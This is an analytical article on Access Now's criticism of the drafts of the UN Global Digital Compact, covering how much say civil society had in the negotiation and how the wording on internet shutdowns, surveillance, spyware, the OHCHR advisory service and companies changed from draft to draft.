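# Access Now's criticism of the drafts of the UN Global Digital Compact

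## The Compact, its drafts and what Access Now said about them

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding United Nations (UN) agreement on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). World leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader political agreement. The UN describes it on its *Global Digital Compact* page as the first comprehensive global framework in its field.

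Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, took part in the consultations from early 2023 and criticised both the process and the drafts. It said that civil society (non-governmental groups, as distinct from states, companies and technical bodies) had too small a role, that the human-rights wording was weak, and that states did not commit to giving up AI uses that violate rights. It made some of these criticisms alone and others jointly with dozens of other signatories.

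### Origin and legal status

The idea for the Compact came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who convened a panel on digital cooperation in 2018 and published a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in 2020. That year, member states promised to improve digital cooperation in a declaration marking the UN's 75th anniversary. Guterres responded with *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report with more than 90 recommendations, in which he proposed a Compact of shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the process, he imagined governments, companies and civil society agreeing on it.

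That would have been a multistakeholder agreement, the UN's term for governance that states share with companies, technical bodies and civil society. The process that followed was multilateral, meaning that states alone decided, although everyone else could advise. General Assembly decision 77/568, which the UN gives as the mandate, provided for "open, transparent and inclusive" consultations, but between governments.

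States gave the Compact five objectives, whose subjects go back to the first draft:

- closing digital divides and speeding up progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals;
- widening access to the digital economy and its benefits;
- fostering an inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space;
- improving international data governance;
- strengthening the international governance of AI.

The Pact and its annexes together form General Assembly resolution 79/1, according to *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents*, a page by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Compact is not a treaty, but in a guide written shortly before the summit, Access Now (2024) argued that it mattered because governments and companies would spend a great deal of money on its shared ideas and because it would create new bodies. The Compact did create new bodies. One of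 them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, where Access Now delivered its *Oral Statement Inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

A non-binding text also affects later negotiations. Once states have accepted a phrase in a UN resolution, it becomes "agreed language" that any delegation can cite when the subject comes up again, and a government that joined the earlier consensus will find it awkward to refuse the same words. This is why diplomats and campaigners argue over single verbs in non-binding texts.

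### From consultation to adoption

In October 2022 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda as co-facilitators to run the negotiation. Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's a year later. Between January and June 2023 the co-facilitators held general consultations with states and other groups, then eight thematic "deep dives" on subjects such as connectivity, data protection, human rights online and AI. A call for written submissions ran until 30 April 2023.

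On 23 February 2024 the co-facilitators circulated "structural elements", an outline of headings and principles that proposed no exact wording, and took comments until 8 March. They published the zero draft of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the first full negotiating text, on 1 April. It already contained an international scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue on AI governance.

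Revision 1 followed on 15 May. The co-facilitators drew on written comments and a first reading with states on 2 and 3 May, according to IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. They extended the scientific panel to other emerging technologies and turned the dialogue into an "International Contact Group", as Digital Watch reported in *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). Revision 2, of 26 June, reversed both changes. Digital Watch also noted lighter language on several of the new mechanisms and a first high-level review set for 2027 in *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024).

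The co-facilitators then tried to close the negotiation. *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, is headed "Draft Under Silence Procedure", which means the text passes unless a state objects before a deadline. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, said in *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) that delegates had 72 hours to object and that the General Assembly first used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. If a state "breaks silence" on particular clauses, only those clauses reopen, according to the DNS Research Federation's *Making sense of the internet*.

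More than ten states broke the silence procedure by objecting, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). De Campos Mello Grijns (2024) wrote in *Democracy as the foundation for a Global Digital Compact*, a commentary for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, that the objections affected 35 paragraphs, including principles and objectives. The co-facilitators planned to settle those paragraphs in talks with individual ambassadors and to resume consultations with states on 19 August.

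Revision 4, dated 27 August, went out under a second silence procedure with a deadline of 29 August. Fiona Alexander (2024) posted an unofficial copy the next day to a mailing list run by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and remarked that the AI panel and the annual dialogue were still in the text. Another participant on the list quoted from a later version, dated 6 September. Both versions limited the whole Compact to "the non-military domain". In Revision 2 that phrase had qualified only a few commitments, and Revision 3 had moved it into the preamble. As the summit opened, Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact itself, with Belarus and North Korea among the sponsors. Leaders adopted the Pact and its annexes the same day.

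### Access Now and its documents

Access Now gives technical help to people at risk online, makes grants to local groups, intervenes in legal cases and runs RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology. It is accredited with the UN's Economic and Social Council, the usual way for non-governmental organisations to get into UN meetings. It was already involved in this process, having co-chaired the 2020 Roadmap's roundtable on digital human rights with the European Union, South Korea and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR).

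Access Now's main spokespeople on the Compact were Peter Micek, whom the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard lists as its General Counsel and UN Advocacy Manager, and Laura O'Brien, then its Senior UN Advocacy Officer. Marwa Fatafta, then interim director of policy, and Rand Hammoud, a surveillance campaigner, each made one statement in the thematic sessions.

Access Now's own contributions begin with its *Oral Statement UN Global Digital Compact Informal Consultations* of 3 February 2023. O'Brien asked states to agree on "do no harm" as a first principle and on a central role for human rights due diligence, the process by which a company or public body finds, prevents and remedies the harm it may do to rights. Micek then asked practical questions, starting with when a zero draft would appear. It appeared fourteen months later.

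Access Now wrote four more statements of its own for the thematic sessions. In Access Now's *Oral Statement UN Global Digital Compact Thematic Deep Dives* (2023), of 13 April, Micek was wary of new institutions and wanted states to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's open annual forum for discussing internet policy without negotiating texts. The other three statements have the same title. On 24 April, O'Brien argued that any restriction on privacy must be legal, necessary and proportionate, meaning that it has a basis in law, meets a real need and goes no further than that need requires. The statement of 8 May, written for Fatafta, defended existing international human rights law, the treaties and rules that oblige states to respect human rights, against the idea that the internet calls for new rights. According to its footnote, it was not delivered orally. On 25 May,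 Hammoud called for an immediate moratorium on the sale and use of spyware until states had safeguards in place.

On 24 May 2023, Access Now and 34 other groups also wrote to the co-facilitators about lost speaking time, in *Civil Society Participation in the United Nations Global Digital Compact Process*. In October 2023, Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published *Joint Recommendations & Resources for the United Nations Global Digital Compact*, a short paper that covers six subjects and lists many UN documents to cite. In December, Access Now was one of five signatories of the *Joint Civil Society Input Pact for the Future*, which is more about the Pact, the Compact's parent document, than about the Compact itself.

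The United Nations' list of papers submitted in response to its 2023 call, *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*, does not include Access Now under its own name, but Access Now's guide mentions joint submissions from April 2023 on gender and on targeted surveillance. Access Now (2024) filed its most detailed individual feedback on 8 March 2024, using the official form on the structural elements. Asked whether the outline captured the key priorities, it answered "Disagree" and proposed new wording section by section.

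That form predates the zero draft by more than three weeks. The fullest criticism of a draft is the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), which Access Now signed with 36 other organisations and individuals after states had broken the silence on Revision 3. Two further texts deal with the adopted Compact. One is Micek's interview with CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, titled *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*. The other is a joint statement on the adoption, which Access Now also signed. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, published the statement in full, and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), another signatory, lists it under 13 December 2024.

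| Text of the Compact | Access Now alone | Access Now with others |
|---|---|---|
| Structural elements, 23 February 2024 | Feedback form, 8 March | None found |
| Zero draft, 1 April | None found | None found |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Oral statement, 21 June | None found |
| Revision 2, 26 June | None found | None found |
| Revision 3, 11 July | None found | Joint brief, 19 July |
| Later texts, August and September | Guide, before the summit | None found |
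| Adopted text, 22 September | Micek's interview | Joint statement, listed under 13 December |

Access Now's list of its work includes the statement on Revision 1, under the date of an online session that the co-facilitators held for non-state groups. The list does not summarize the statement and includes nothing on the zero draft or Revision 2. The guide has only a few paragraphs of criticism, aimed at what it calls the latest draft, with no version number. The main source for Access Now's views on particular clauses in mid-2024 is therefore a text that 37 signatories had to agree on.

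How much this matters depends on the demand. Some wording appears in both kinds of document. The call for a spyware moratorium in the March 2024 form repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from the five-group input of the previous December. In the July brief, the signatories left out that call and made a milder request, that states use targeted surveillance only in compliance with human rights law. Access Now had not dropped the subject, however. Weeks later, it complained in its guide that the Compact did not mention spyware at all. The joint brief is therefore good evidence of what Access Now was willing to sign, but weaker evidence of the most it wanted.

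### Holding a draft against agreed language

Access Now tends to argue in the same way whether it writes alone or with others. It compares a passage of the draft with an earlier UN text on the same point, preferably one that states adopted by consensus, and asks negotiators to bring the draft up to that standard. It did this for the section on AI in the March 2024 form, using phrases from resolution 78/213 on human rights and digital technologies, which the General Assembly had recently adopted by consensus. This approach lets a small organisation with no vote tell governments that it is asking only for what they have already accepted.

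The method works less well where no such text exists. Of the four documents that Access Now and ECNL recommended on surveillance, three are reports or statements by the High Commissioner or independent UN experts. They carry authority, but states did not negotiate them and can more easily set them aside. Agreed language also sets only a minimum. Access Now regretted in its guide that the Compact reflected "baseline standards" and did not advance norms, but a campaign that relies on earlier resolutions will mostly defend that baseline.

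Some appeals to precedent are less convincing than others. In the July brief, the signatories objected to Revision 3's description of the internet as "reliable". They called the word a novel term, open to misreading, and preferred "stable", which states had used in the Tunis Agenda of 2005, an outcome of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). But in a paper nine months earlier, Access Now and ECNL had urged states to ensure an "open, free, interoperable, secure and reliable internet". The request for consistent terms was reasonable, but the suggestion that "reliable" might signal a materially different internet is hard to reconcile with that paper.

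The signatories had a better case on the IGF. Revisions 1 and 2 had described it as a place to discuss "public policy issues related to the Internet", and Revision 3 narrowed this to "Internet governance issues". The signatories opposed the change, citing the General Assembly's 2015 resolution on the WSIS review, in which states had reaffirmed that managing the internet involves both technical and public policy questions. The adopted Compact kept the narrower phrase. Seven months after the brief, O'Brien argued in Access Now's *Oral Statement UN Global Digital Compact Stakeholder Consultation* (2025) that the new AI dialogue should not encroach on the IGF. She supported this by quoting the Compact's description of the forum as the "primary multi-stakeholder platform for discussion of Internet governance issues". The description used the narrower phrase Access Now had opposed, but it was by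 then the best agreed language available.

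## What counts as meaningful participation by civil society

Access Now's complaint about participation combines four demands from civil society groups: time to speak, access to the drafts, influence on the wording and a place in the bodies that the Compact would create. The evidence for each demand is different and leads to a different conclusion.

### Time to speak

On 2 May 2023, six days before the thematic session on human rights online, the Swedish and Rwandan co-facilitators told states that each remaining session would last half a day (Eneström and Gatete, 2023). They explained that earlier sessions had not needed the full day and said they hoped the change would help states stay engaged.

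The sessions were cut from six hours to three. In a joint letter of 24 May, published by APC, Access Now and its co-signatories acknowledged that previous sessions had ended early, but they were concerned about the order of speakers. Civil society had mostly spoken last, often at about the fourth hour, so a three-hour meeting would end before its usual turn. The signatories wrote that on 8 May many groups, including some with confirmed places, did not get to speak, and others had to stop after three minutes.

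The complaint about the three-minute limit is the least persuasive of these, because the co-facilitators had set the same limit for states. The complaint about who came first is better founded, since both invited briefers were UN officials and the signatories say that states, UN agencies and companies then took precedence over human rights groups.

Access Now had intended Fatafta's undelivered statement for that session. Time probably ran out, but this is not certain because the footnote in Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact Thematic Deep Dives* (2023) gives no reason for the change and the joint letter does not name the speakers who lost their places. Access Now spoke at other sessions. IT for Change, a digital-rights group based in India, took part in its fourth consultation on 14 June, according to its *Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2023). The co-facilitators had not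 excluded civil society, though its access was uneven.

The May letter contained six requests. Much of the evidence of what happened to them is in later invitations, especially one sent on 16 April 2024 by Eneström and Milambo (2024), by then the co-facilitators from Sweden and Zambia.

| Request in May 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Clear criteria for the order of speakers, balanced across groups | Partly met: by April 2024 coalitions spoke first, and single organisations followed if time allowed, but there was no stated rule on balance |
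| A part of each session reserved for civil society | Partly met: non-state groups had separate online sessions in 2024, shared with companies and technical bodies |
| A summary after each thematic session | Not met: the co-facilitators issued one assessment of all eight sessions in September 2023 |
| All written statements in one place online | Largely met: by April 2024 the co-facilitators said that all submissions were on the technology envoy's website |
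| Registration and speaker forms sent out again before each session | Largely met: invitations in June 2023 and April 2024 had registration links, and the second also covered requests to speak |
| Continued consultation by the UN technology envoy, including at RightsCon in June 2023 | Unclear: the signatories of the joint statement on the adopted Compact still faulted the envoy's office for a lack of meaningful engagement |

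The missing summaries matter because the only assessment, the United Nations' three-page *Global Digital Compact Issues paper* (2023), describes "broad support" and "convergence" without saying who held which view. The co-facilitators wrote that the digital future should be "anchored in human rights". They gave connectivity, data, AI, gender and sustainability their own paragraphs, but did not give one to human rights online or mention internet shutdowns or surveillance. The signatories had warned that the shortened session could weaken the treatment of human rights online in later documents. The omissions are consistent with that warning, but it is hard to blame them on lost speaking time alone, because the signatories also wrote that states had taken a keen interest in the session.

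The four separate sessions that followed the zero draft in 2024 lasted six and a half hours in total, about as long as the signatories had wanted for one theme in 2023. A 90-minute meeting has room for at most 30 three-minute statements, but the co-facilitators had by then received more than 550 written inputs on behalf of over 6,000 entities. Separate sessions also kept civil society apart from the states it wanted to persuade. In a letter of 3 June, Eneström and Milambo (2024) merely encouraged states to "listen in".

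### Access to the drafts

Non-state groups had a reasonable chance to comment on the published text of the first two drafts before governments went through it. They discussed the zero draft on 24 April 2024, about a week before states began their first reading, and Revision 1 on 21 May, about two weeks before the second reading.

This order broke down in June. The co-facilitators had planned to present Revision 2 to non-state groups on 21 June, but the draft is dated 26 June. The United Nations record lists no other session for non-state groups until 22 August. By then, states had objected to Revision 3 under the silence procedure. IT for Change spoke about that draft on 22 August, also on behalf of a wider coalition, according to its *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024). Revision 4 is dated five days later.

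Revision 3 was also the first draft that the co-facilitators did not publish when they sent it to states. The joint July brief published by ECNL pointed out that the draft was still not public on 19 July, three days after the deadline for objections.

In practice, the text leaked immediately. Jorge Cancio of the Swiss communications office shared it on an open ICANN mailing list on 12 July, in the email thread *GDC Rev 3_silence procedure.pdf* (2024), and Samantha Dickinson posted a comparison with Revision 2 the same day. The Internet Society had a clause-by-clause table ready by 15 July. Well-connected organisations could therefore read the draft and lobby governments before the deadline, but the groups that most needed official publication could not, because they lacked a friendly delegate or access to the right mailing list.

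The July signatories had evidently seen the text, since they cited its paragraphs by number, but they were mistaken about one change. They took the word "reliable" to be new, when it was already in paragraph 28(a) of Revision 2, which was public, and the sentence around it is identical in both drafts. It had not replaced "stable" either, because both drafts also referred to a stable internet in paragraph 26. The adopted Compact kept "reliable".

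### Influence on the wording

After the adoption, Micek told CIVICUS that the process "genuinely sought to include diverse voices" but fell short, and that it was unclear how submissions had been "captured in the final text". This is a narrower claim than that nobody listened, and easier to defend. The co-facilitators put the submissions online, but they do not seem to have explained which proposals they accepted or why they turned others down.

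Some outside views did reach the text. ICANN wrote in *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) that the zero draft made it clear that "the voices of the technical community and ICANN were heard". It gave three examples: the draft did not establish a multilateral Digital Cooperation Forum, it recognised the technical community as a separate group, and it supported the IGF. Access Now had taken a similar position on new institutions and the IGF in April 2023.

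The general wording on internet governance also moved closer to what Access Now wanted. In paragraph 27 of Revision 2, states would have reaffirmed "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches". In Revision 3, the co-facilitators dropped the reference to multilateral approaches and listed civil society among the groups whose "full involvement" was necessary. Under the adopted paragraph 27, internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". ICANN and many engineers had also wanted stronger wording of this sort, and some governments probably did too. Without published reasons, no one outside the negotiation can tell whose request led to the changes.

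The July signatories did not get the broader description of the IGF restored, but how much they lost is debatable. The Internet Society considered the internet-governance sections of Revision 3 "a good compromise". The WSIS definition of internet governance covers the rules and programmes that shape the "evolution and use" of the internet, which includes a good deal of public policy. It less clearly covers AI or data governance, for which the Compact was setting up separate bodies and processes.

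### A place in what comes next

In Revisions 2 and 3, states invited civil society, companies and others to endorse the Compact and help carry it out. The July signatories asked how anyone could endorse "a text that has been negotiated only among States". The adopted Compact kept the invitation, and on its website the UN now asks organisations to join.

The signatories also complained that non-state groups had no meaningful part in designing the new bodies. Under Revision 2, new co-facilitators would have consulted states and other stakeholders on how to set up the AI panel and the AI dialogue. Revision 3 turned this into an "intergovernmental process" that would only consult other groups. But it also gave those groups a larger role in the dialogue itself, which the signatories did not mention. In Revision 2 the dialogue was to bring together member states, with "inputs" from others, while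 Revision 3 described it as "involving governments and all relevant stakeholders".

The signatories had less success on the proposed UN coordination office. Revision 2 committed states to creating a "lean office" that would absorb the technology envoy's staff and budget, and called for the Secretary-General to "consult widely" before proposing the details. The signatories wanted an assessment of gaps in coordination before anyone agreed to an office. In the adopted Compact, states asked the Secretary-General to consult member states, a narrower group. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies existed by December 2025.

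The signatories objected to concentrating digital policy work in New York because the UN's headquarters restricts the entry of civil society organisations. For twenty years, they argued, digital policy had developed in institutions and forums where a wide range of groups could take part. They also argued that working in New York would be harder on governments from poorer countries. The objection has some force, although location was not the only barrier. During the 2023 sessions, non-state groups could join remotely, while states had to speak in person in New York. The AI dialogue opened in Geneva rather than New York.

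### Whether states should decide alone

Taken together, these complaints make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments need civil society to help carry out the Compact, and they ask it to endorse the text.
2. Those whom governments ask to endorse and carry out an agreement should have a meaningful part in making it.
3. Civil society did not have a meaningful part in making the Compact.
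4. The process was therefore deficient, and the UN should design the follow-up together with civil society.

The co-facilitators acknowledged in Revision 2 that implementation could "only succeed with the active engagement" of companies, academics, technical bodies and civil society. The disagreement is over what counts as meaningful participation.

A defender of the process could reply that only states answer for UN commitments, to other governments and, in democracies, to voters, while no electorate chose Access Now or the other signatories. This is a good reason not to give these groups a veto or a seat as co-negotiators, but it doesn't justify withholding a draft from them or leaving their proposals unanswered, since states would still make the decision. The reply is also weak where a government shuts down networks or spies on its critics, because the people affected cannot rely on that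 government to represent them at the UN.

The question about endorsement is overstated, because people often endorse agreements they did not help write. The signatories of the later joint statement, published by ARTICLE 19, were more careful. They said that their support for the Compact or its implementation "should not be interpreted as an endorsement of a process" that had failed to engage with them.

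Internet engineers made a related case on different grounds in *An Open Letter to the United Nations*, dated 1 July 2024. They wrote that non-government groups had had "only weak ways to participate". They argued that open, voluntary standards bodies had built and maintained the internet for decades, and that centralised governance does not suit a network with no centre of control. Ermert's *Renowned internet developers warn against centralization of network governance* reports almost 40 signatories, including Vint Cerf, who helped to design the internet's basic protocols. Cerf told Ermert that more state oversight was almost inevitable and that the follow-up would be decisive, including whether states opened intergovernmental processes to users and engineers.

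The engineers admitted that technical architecture cannot by itself deal with abuse, misinformation or inequality. Their record therefore strongly supports leaving technical standards to open bodies, but it is a weaker guide to how the UN should handle development finance or data protection, which take up much of the Compact. Access Now's argument applies more broadly because it rests on the rights of the people affected.

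The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups, wrote in reply to the engineers that it valued their work and wanted them involved, but that a state-led compact was necessary to check large technology companies. This argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants more "multistakeholder" governance, since companies are stakeholders too and can usually afford to send more people. The May 2023 letter had already complained that companies got to speak while human rights groups waited.

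The July signatories agreed that governments must hold big technology companies to account, but feared that centralised, state-run governance would itself favour companies unless it expressly included civil society and engineers. The two positions are compatible if states make the decisions but have to publish their drafts and reasons. Civil society was not sharply divided on this. APC signed the July brief and also published the rejoinder. On 22 August the Forum, represented by IT for Change, criticised Revision 3 for sidestepping the WSIS mandate and lacking "a robust human rights scaffolding".

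Neither the co-facilitators nor Amandeep Singh Gill, the technology envoy, appears to have replied publicly to the joint letter, the brief or the engineers. The co-facilitators came closest to a defence in their September 2023 assessment, which described "an unprecedented level of informal consultations" with thousands of representatives. This addresses the charge that they did not consult, but not Micek's question about what happened to the submissions. The Internet Governance Forum (2024) was more sympathetic. In a letter of 19 August, it called the arrangements "challenging for all stakeholders", praised the co-facilitators' good faith and supported much of Revision 3.

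### The same demands in the 2025 review

Access Now brought its demands to WSIS+20, the UN's 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society. O'Brien's statement to an online consultation on 10 June, Access Now's *WSIS+20 Virtual Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), followed priorities that the organization shared with a coalition of digital-rights groups. She asked states to secure the future and funding of the IGF, and to carry out the Compact through the WSIS institutions to avoid duplication. She also wanted them to promote and apply the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, principles for open policymaking from the NETmundial+10 conference of April 2024.

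States conceded most on the IGF. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December, they made it a permanent UN forum. Its mandate had previously needed periodic renewal. They also promised it a secretariat with "appropriate staffing and resources" and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. In Revision 3 they had offered only "voluntary funding", but the new funding still depends on a later budget decision.

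The new text also restores part of the broader scope that the July 2024 signatories had defended. It keeps the phrase "Internet governance issues" but adds "including emerging issues" and refers to paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, which gives the Internet Governance Forum a mandate to discuss public policy.

O'Brien got less on the other two points. States took note of the São Paulo guidelines without committing to follow them. They also asked UN agencies to draw up a joint plan for WSIS and the Compact, according to *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* by CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society. But the Compact kept its own coordination office.

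The negotiators also argued over whether the IGF should have a track for governments. CADE reported that some saw it as a way to get states to discuss digital policy with one another, while others feared it would make the forum less open. In the compromise, states called on the forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders", but did not define participation.

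## What makes human-rights wording strong or weak

Access Now's second main complaint was that the Compact's wording on human rights was weak. The organization did not set out a general standard for strong wording, but its own objections and those it signed with others mostly concern four features of a clause.

The strength of a human-rights clause depends partly on the law it names. International law includes rules on matters such as sovereignty and trade as well as human rights, so a government can read a bare reference to "international law" in more than one way. The verb matters too, since states can condemn a practice, promise to refrain from it or merely acknowledge that someone else is dealing with it. Conditions such as legality, necessity and proportionality give critics specific standards to hold a government to. A clause that begins "We commit to" is a promise by the governments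 adopting it, while "We call on" is a request to somebody else.

| Subject | Zero draft | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet shutdowns | 26(d): refrain; restrictions must meet "legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination" | 28(d): same tests; adds "measures that target Internet access" | 28(d): no change | 29(d): refrain from both; no tests |
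| Surveillance and encryption | 28(d): laws "consistent with international standards and norms" on privacy, free expression and other rights | 30(d): laws "in compliance with international law" | 30(d): no change | 31(d): no change |
| OHCHR advisory service | 22: request a proposal for its "establishment" | 24: "take note" of OHCHR's efforts, within existing resources | 24: "acknowledge" them, with existing and voluntary resources | 24: "acknowledge" them, with voluntary resources |
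| Companies | 23: call on them to "incorporate human rights law and principles" | 25: call on them to "respect international human rights and principles" | 25: no change | 25: no change |

These clauses mostly became weaker, but the general provisions on human rights became stronger. In paragraph 21(a) of the zero draft, states promised that national laws on digital technologies would comply with "international law". By Revision 2, the co-facilitators had added "including international human rights law". They had also expanded a vague promise of "appropriate safeguards" to cover human rights due diligence, oversight and remedies. States also made a new commitment not to restrict the free flow of information in ways that break international law. All three changes are in paragraph 23 of the adopted Compact.

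### Internet shutdowns

Access Now coordinates #KeepItOn, a coalition of several hundred organisations that campaigns against internet shutdowns and counts them. Its statement for the May 2023 session on human rights online put the 2022 total at 187 shutdowns in 35 countries. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) gives the latest total, 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The count includes blocked platforms as well as complete blackouts, and 125 of the 2025 cases were related to armed conflict. The 2025 total was a record, reached the year after states promised to refrain from shutdowns, but wars and better monitoring can both raise the count, so it is weak evidence of the Compact's effect.

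In Revisions 2 and 3, the clause on shutdowns would have committed states to refrain from shutdowns and from measures that target internet access. It would also have committed them to ensure that any restrictions on internet services or free expression met the tests of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. In Revision 4, the co-facilitators replaced those tests with a requirement that restrictions be in "accordance with national legislation, compliant with international law", as the DNS Research Federation (DNSRF) reported in *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024).

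Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy, wrote in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) that Russia and several developing countries, including India, Eritrea and Iran, still broke the silence on Revision 4, objecting mainly to its references to human rights and its condemnation of shutdowns. Access Now attributes 65 of the 2025 shutdowns to authorities in India, 20 to Russia and 11 to Iran, and says the true figure for Russia may be in the hundreds or thousands.

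In the adopted paragraph 29(d), states kept the promise to refrain but dropped the second half of the clause. Access Now treated this as a lost safeguard, writing in its guide that the text rightly told governments to refrain but "lacks any consequences, or references to international human rights or norms". The loss matters most for smaller disruptions. A government that blocks one messaging service can deny that it has shut down the internet, but the second half of the clause would have covered the block whatever the government called it. Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights and digital policy, had raised a similar problem in April. Its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) asked for the clause to follow earlier agreed language against "full or partial" network disruptions.

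States may instead have closed a loophole, because a sentence about acceptable restrictions implies that some are acceptable, while a bare promise to refrain has no exceptions. This is a good argument against Revision 4, under which a government could have passed a law authorising shutdowns and then cited it. It is a less convincing defence of dropping the Revision 3 wording, because the tests there applied to restrictions other than shutdowns. Removing them took away a second promise without making the promise to refrain from shutdowns any stricter.

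Part of that second promise survives in paragraph 23(d), on the free flow of information. The tests come from human rights law, which binds states whether or not the Compact repeats it, so campaigners mainly lost a convenient sentence to quote against a government. Some of them might have given up more. The alternative clause in the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024) began with the same words as paragraph 23(d) and added protection for journalists and human rights defenders, but it left out the word "shutdowns".

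Micek told CIVICUS that the Compact "only called on states to refrain" from shutdowns, whereas earlier UN resolutions had condemned them. He was right that condemnation is missing, and this matters because a government can promise to refrain from future shutdowns without admitting that past ones were wrong. But the Compact's wording is stronger than he suggested. In paragraph 29, states "commit to" refrain, which is a promise about their own conduct, and the agreed language that Global Partners Digital preferred also used "refrain". The Compact falls short of that language mainly because it does not mention partial disruptions.

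### Surveillance, encryption and spyware

The clause on surveillance and encryption lost its detail before Revision 3. Under the zero draft, states would have ensured that their laws were consistent with norms on privacy, free expression, due process, access to information and "effective recourse". By Revision 2, only compliance with international law remained, and the wording did not change again. Revision 2 was public, so the secrecy of Revision 3 cannot explain the change.

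The new sentence is firmer in one respect, because it calls for compliance with law rather than consistency with "standards and norms", some of which are not binding. But legislators can no longer tell from it what to check.

The joint July brief, published by ECNL, objected that the paragraph named only "international law". It called for states to refrain from mass surveillance and to use targeted surveillance only where it met the tests of human rights law. It also called for support for anonymity and for end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. For this it cited two UN resolutions, including Human Rights Council resolution 54/21 on privacy. The Internet Society also used resolution 54/21 to argue for a smaller change, restoring the references to privacy and free expression, but neither proposal succeeded.

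The missing words "human rights" are a smaller problem than the lack of any rule on mass surveillance or support for encryption in the other paragraphs. Paragraph 23(a) already commits states to making laws relevant to digital technologies comply with human rights law, and surveillance laws clearly fall into that category.

Micek nevertheless told CIVICUS, inaccurately, that the Compact "mentions the need for strong encryption". Paragraph 31(d) mentions encryption only as a subject of legislation, and would cover laws that weaken it as well as laws that protect it. Access Now had been more accurate in its earlier guide. There it quoted the sentence from the latest draft and welcomed it, but wrote that human rights "need a stronger boost than this".

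The text is furthest from what Access Now wanted in its treatment of spyware, software that secretly gives someone access to another person's phone or computer. In its feedback of 8 March, Access Now (2024) called for an immediate moratorium on the export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of targeted surveillance technologies "until rigorous human rights safeguards are in place". It also wanted a ban on products and vendors that enable human rights abuses.

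Access Now's proposed moratorium would require states to create safeguards before anyone could sell or use these tools again. Paragraph 31(d) of the Compact instead lets states keep buying and using them while they bring their laws into line with international law. The states gave themselves until 2030 to do this, even though international law already binds them.

The case for acting first is that spyware works in secret. People who do not know they are under surveillance cannot go to court, so a remedy that depends on their complaint will often come too late or not at all. O'Brien had been similarly strict in Access Now's April 2023 statement, arguing that surveillance should face "the highest restrictions if permitted at all".

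Access Now is right that the Compact fails to mention spyware, and the omission is not justified. But police also use targeted surveillance to investigate serious crime, and a general moratorium would stop lawful operations along with abusive ones. Access Now did not say who would decide when the safeguards were rigorous enough, and it had little agreed language to cite. These are reasons for a narrower rule, such as independent approval for each use or a ban on exports to governments that have abused the tools.

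### The OHCHR advisory service

Guterres had proposed a service through which OHCHR would give governments, companies and others practical advice on human rights and technology. Access Now supported the idea in its March 2024 feedback. In the zero draft, states asked the Secretary-General for a proposal to establish the service, for the General Assembly to consider. The wording soon weakened, from "We support" in Revision 1 to "We take note" in Revision 2, according to Digital Watch. In UN usage, "take note" normally signals neither approval nor disapproval.

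The July signatories complained that the paragraph on the OHCHR service "has been weakened" in Revision 3. It is clearly weaker than in the zero draft, but the comparison with Revision 2 is less clear. Revision 3 dropped the service's formal name and the word "establishment", but it also replaced "take note" with "acknowledge", which is slightly more favourable, and allowed voluntary contributions, whereas Revision 2 had offered only existing resources. In the adopted paragraph, states kept the voluntary contributions and removed the reference to existing resources, so OHCHR could run the service if donors paid for it.

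Funding has probably mattered more than the verb. The United Nations' undated *Objective 3.2* page, which tracks the commitment, lists one completed milestone, a side event that OHCHR held with the United Kingdom and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments. The service's expansion is still "in progress" and depends on available resources. OHCHR planned to prepare fundraising materials and extend pilot advice on a narrow range of topics in 2025, then aim for a broader expansion in 2026. This is well short of the permanent UN service that the zero draft might have led to.

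Micek still called the mention "a positive step", while noting that the service was limited to voluntary funding. That seems fair, since OHCHR can show donors a paragraph that every government in the consensus accepted, even if none of them promised to pay.

### Companies

Access Now got more of the wording it wanted on companies than its later criticism suggests. In March 2024, it asked for a reference to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the UN's main standard for corporate conduct, and for companies to carry out due diligence and human rights impact assessments. The adopted Compact includes all three. In paragraph 22, states call on the private sector to apply the Guiding Principles. Paragraph 25 covers due diligence and impact assessments "throughout the technology life cycle", as well as access to an effective remedy.

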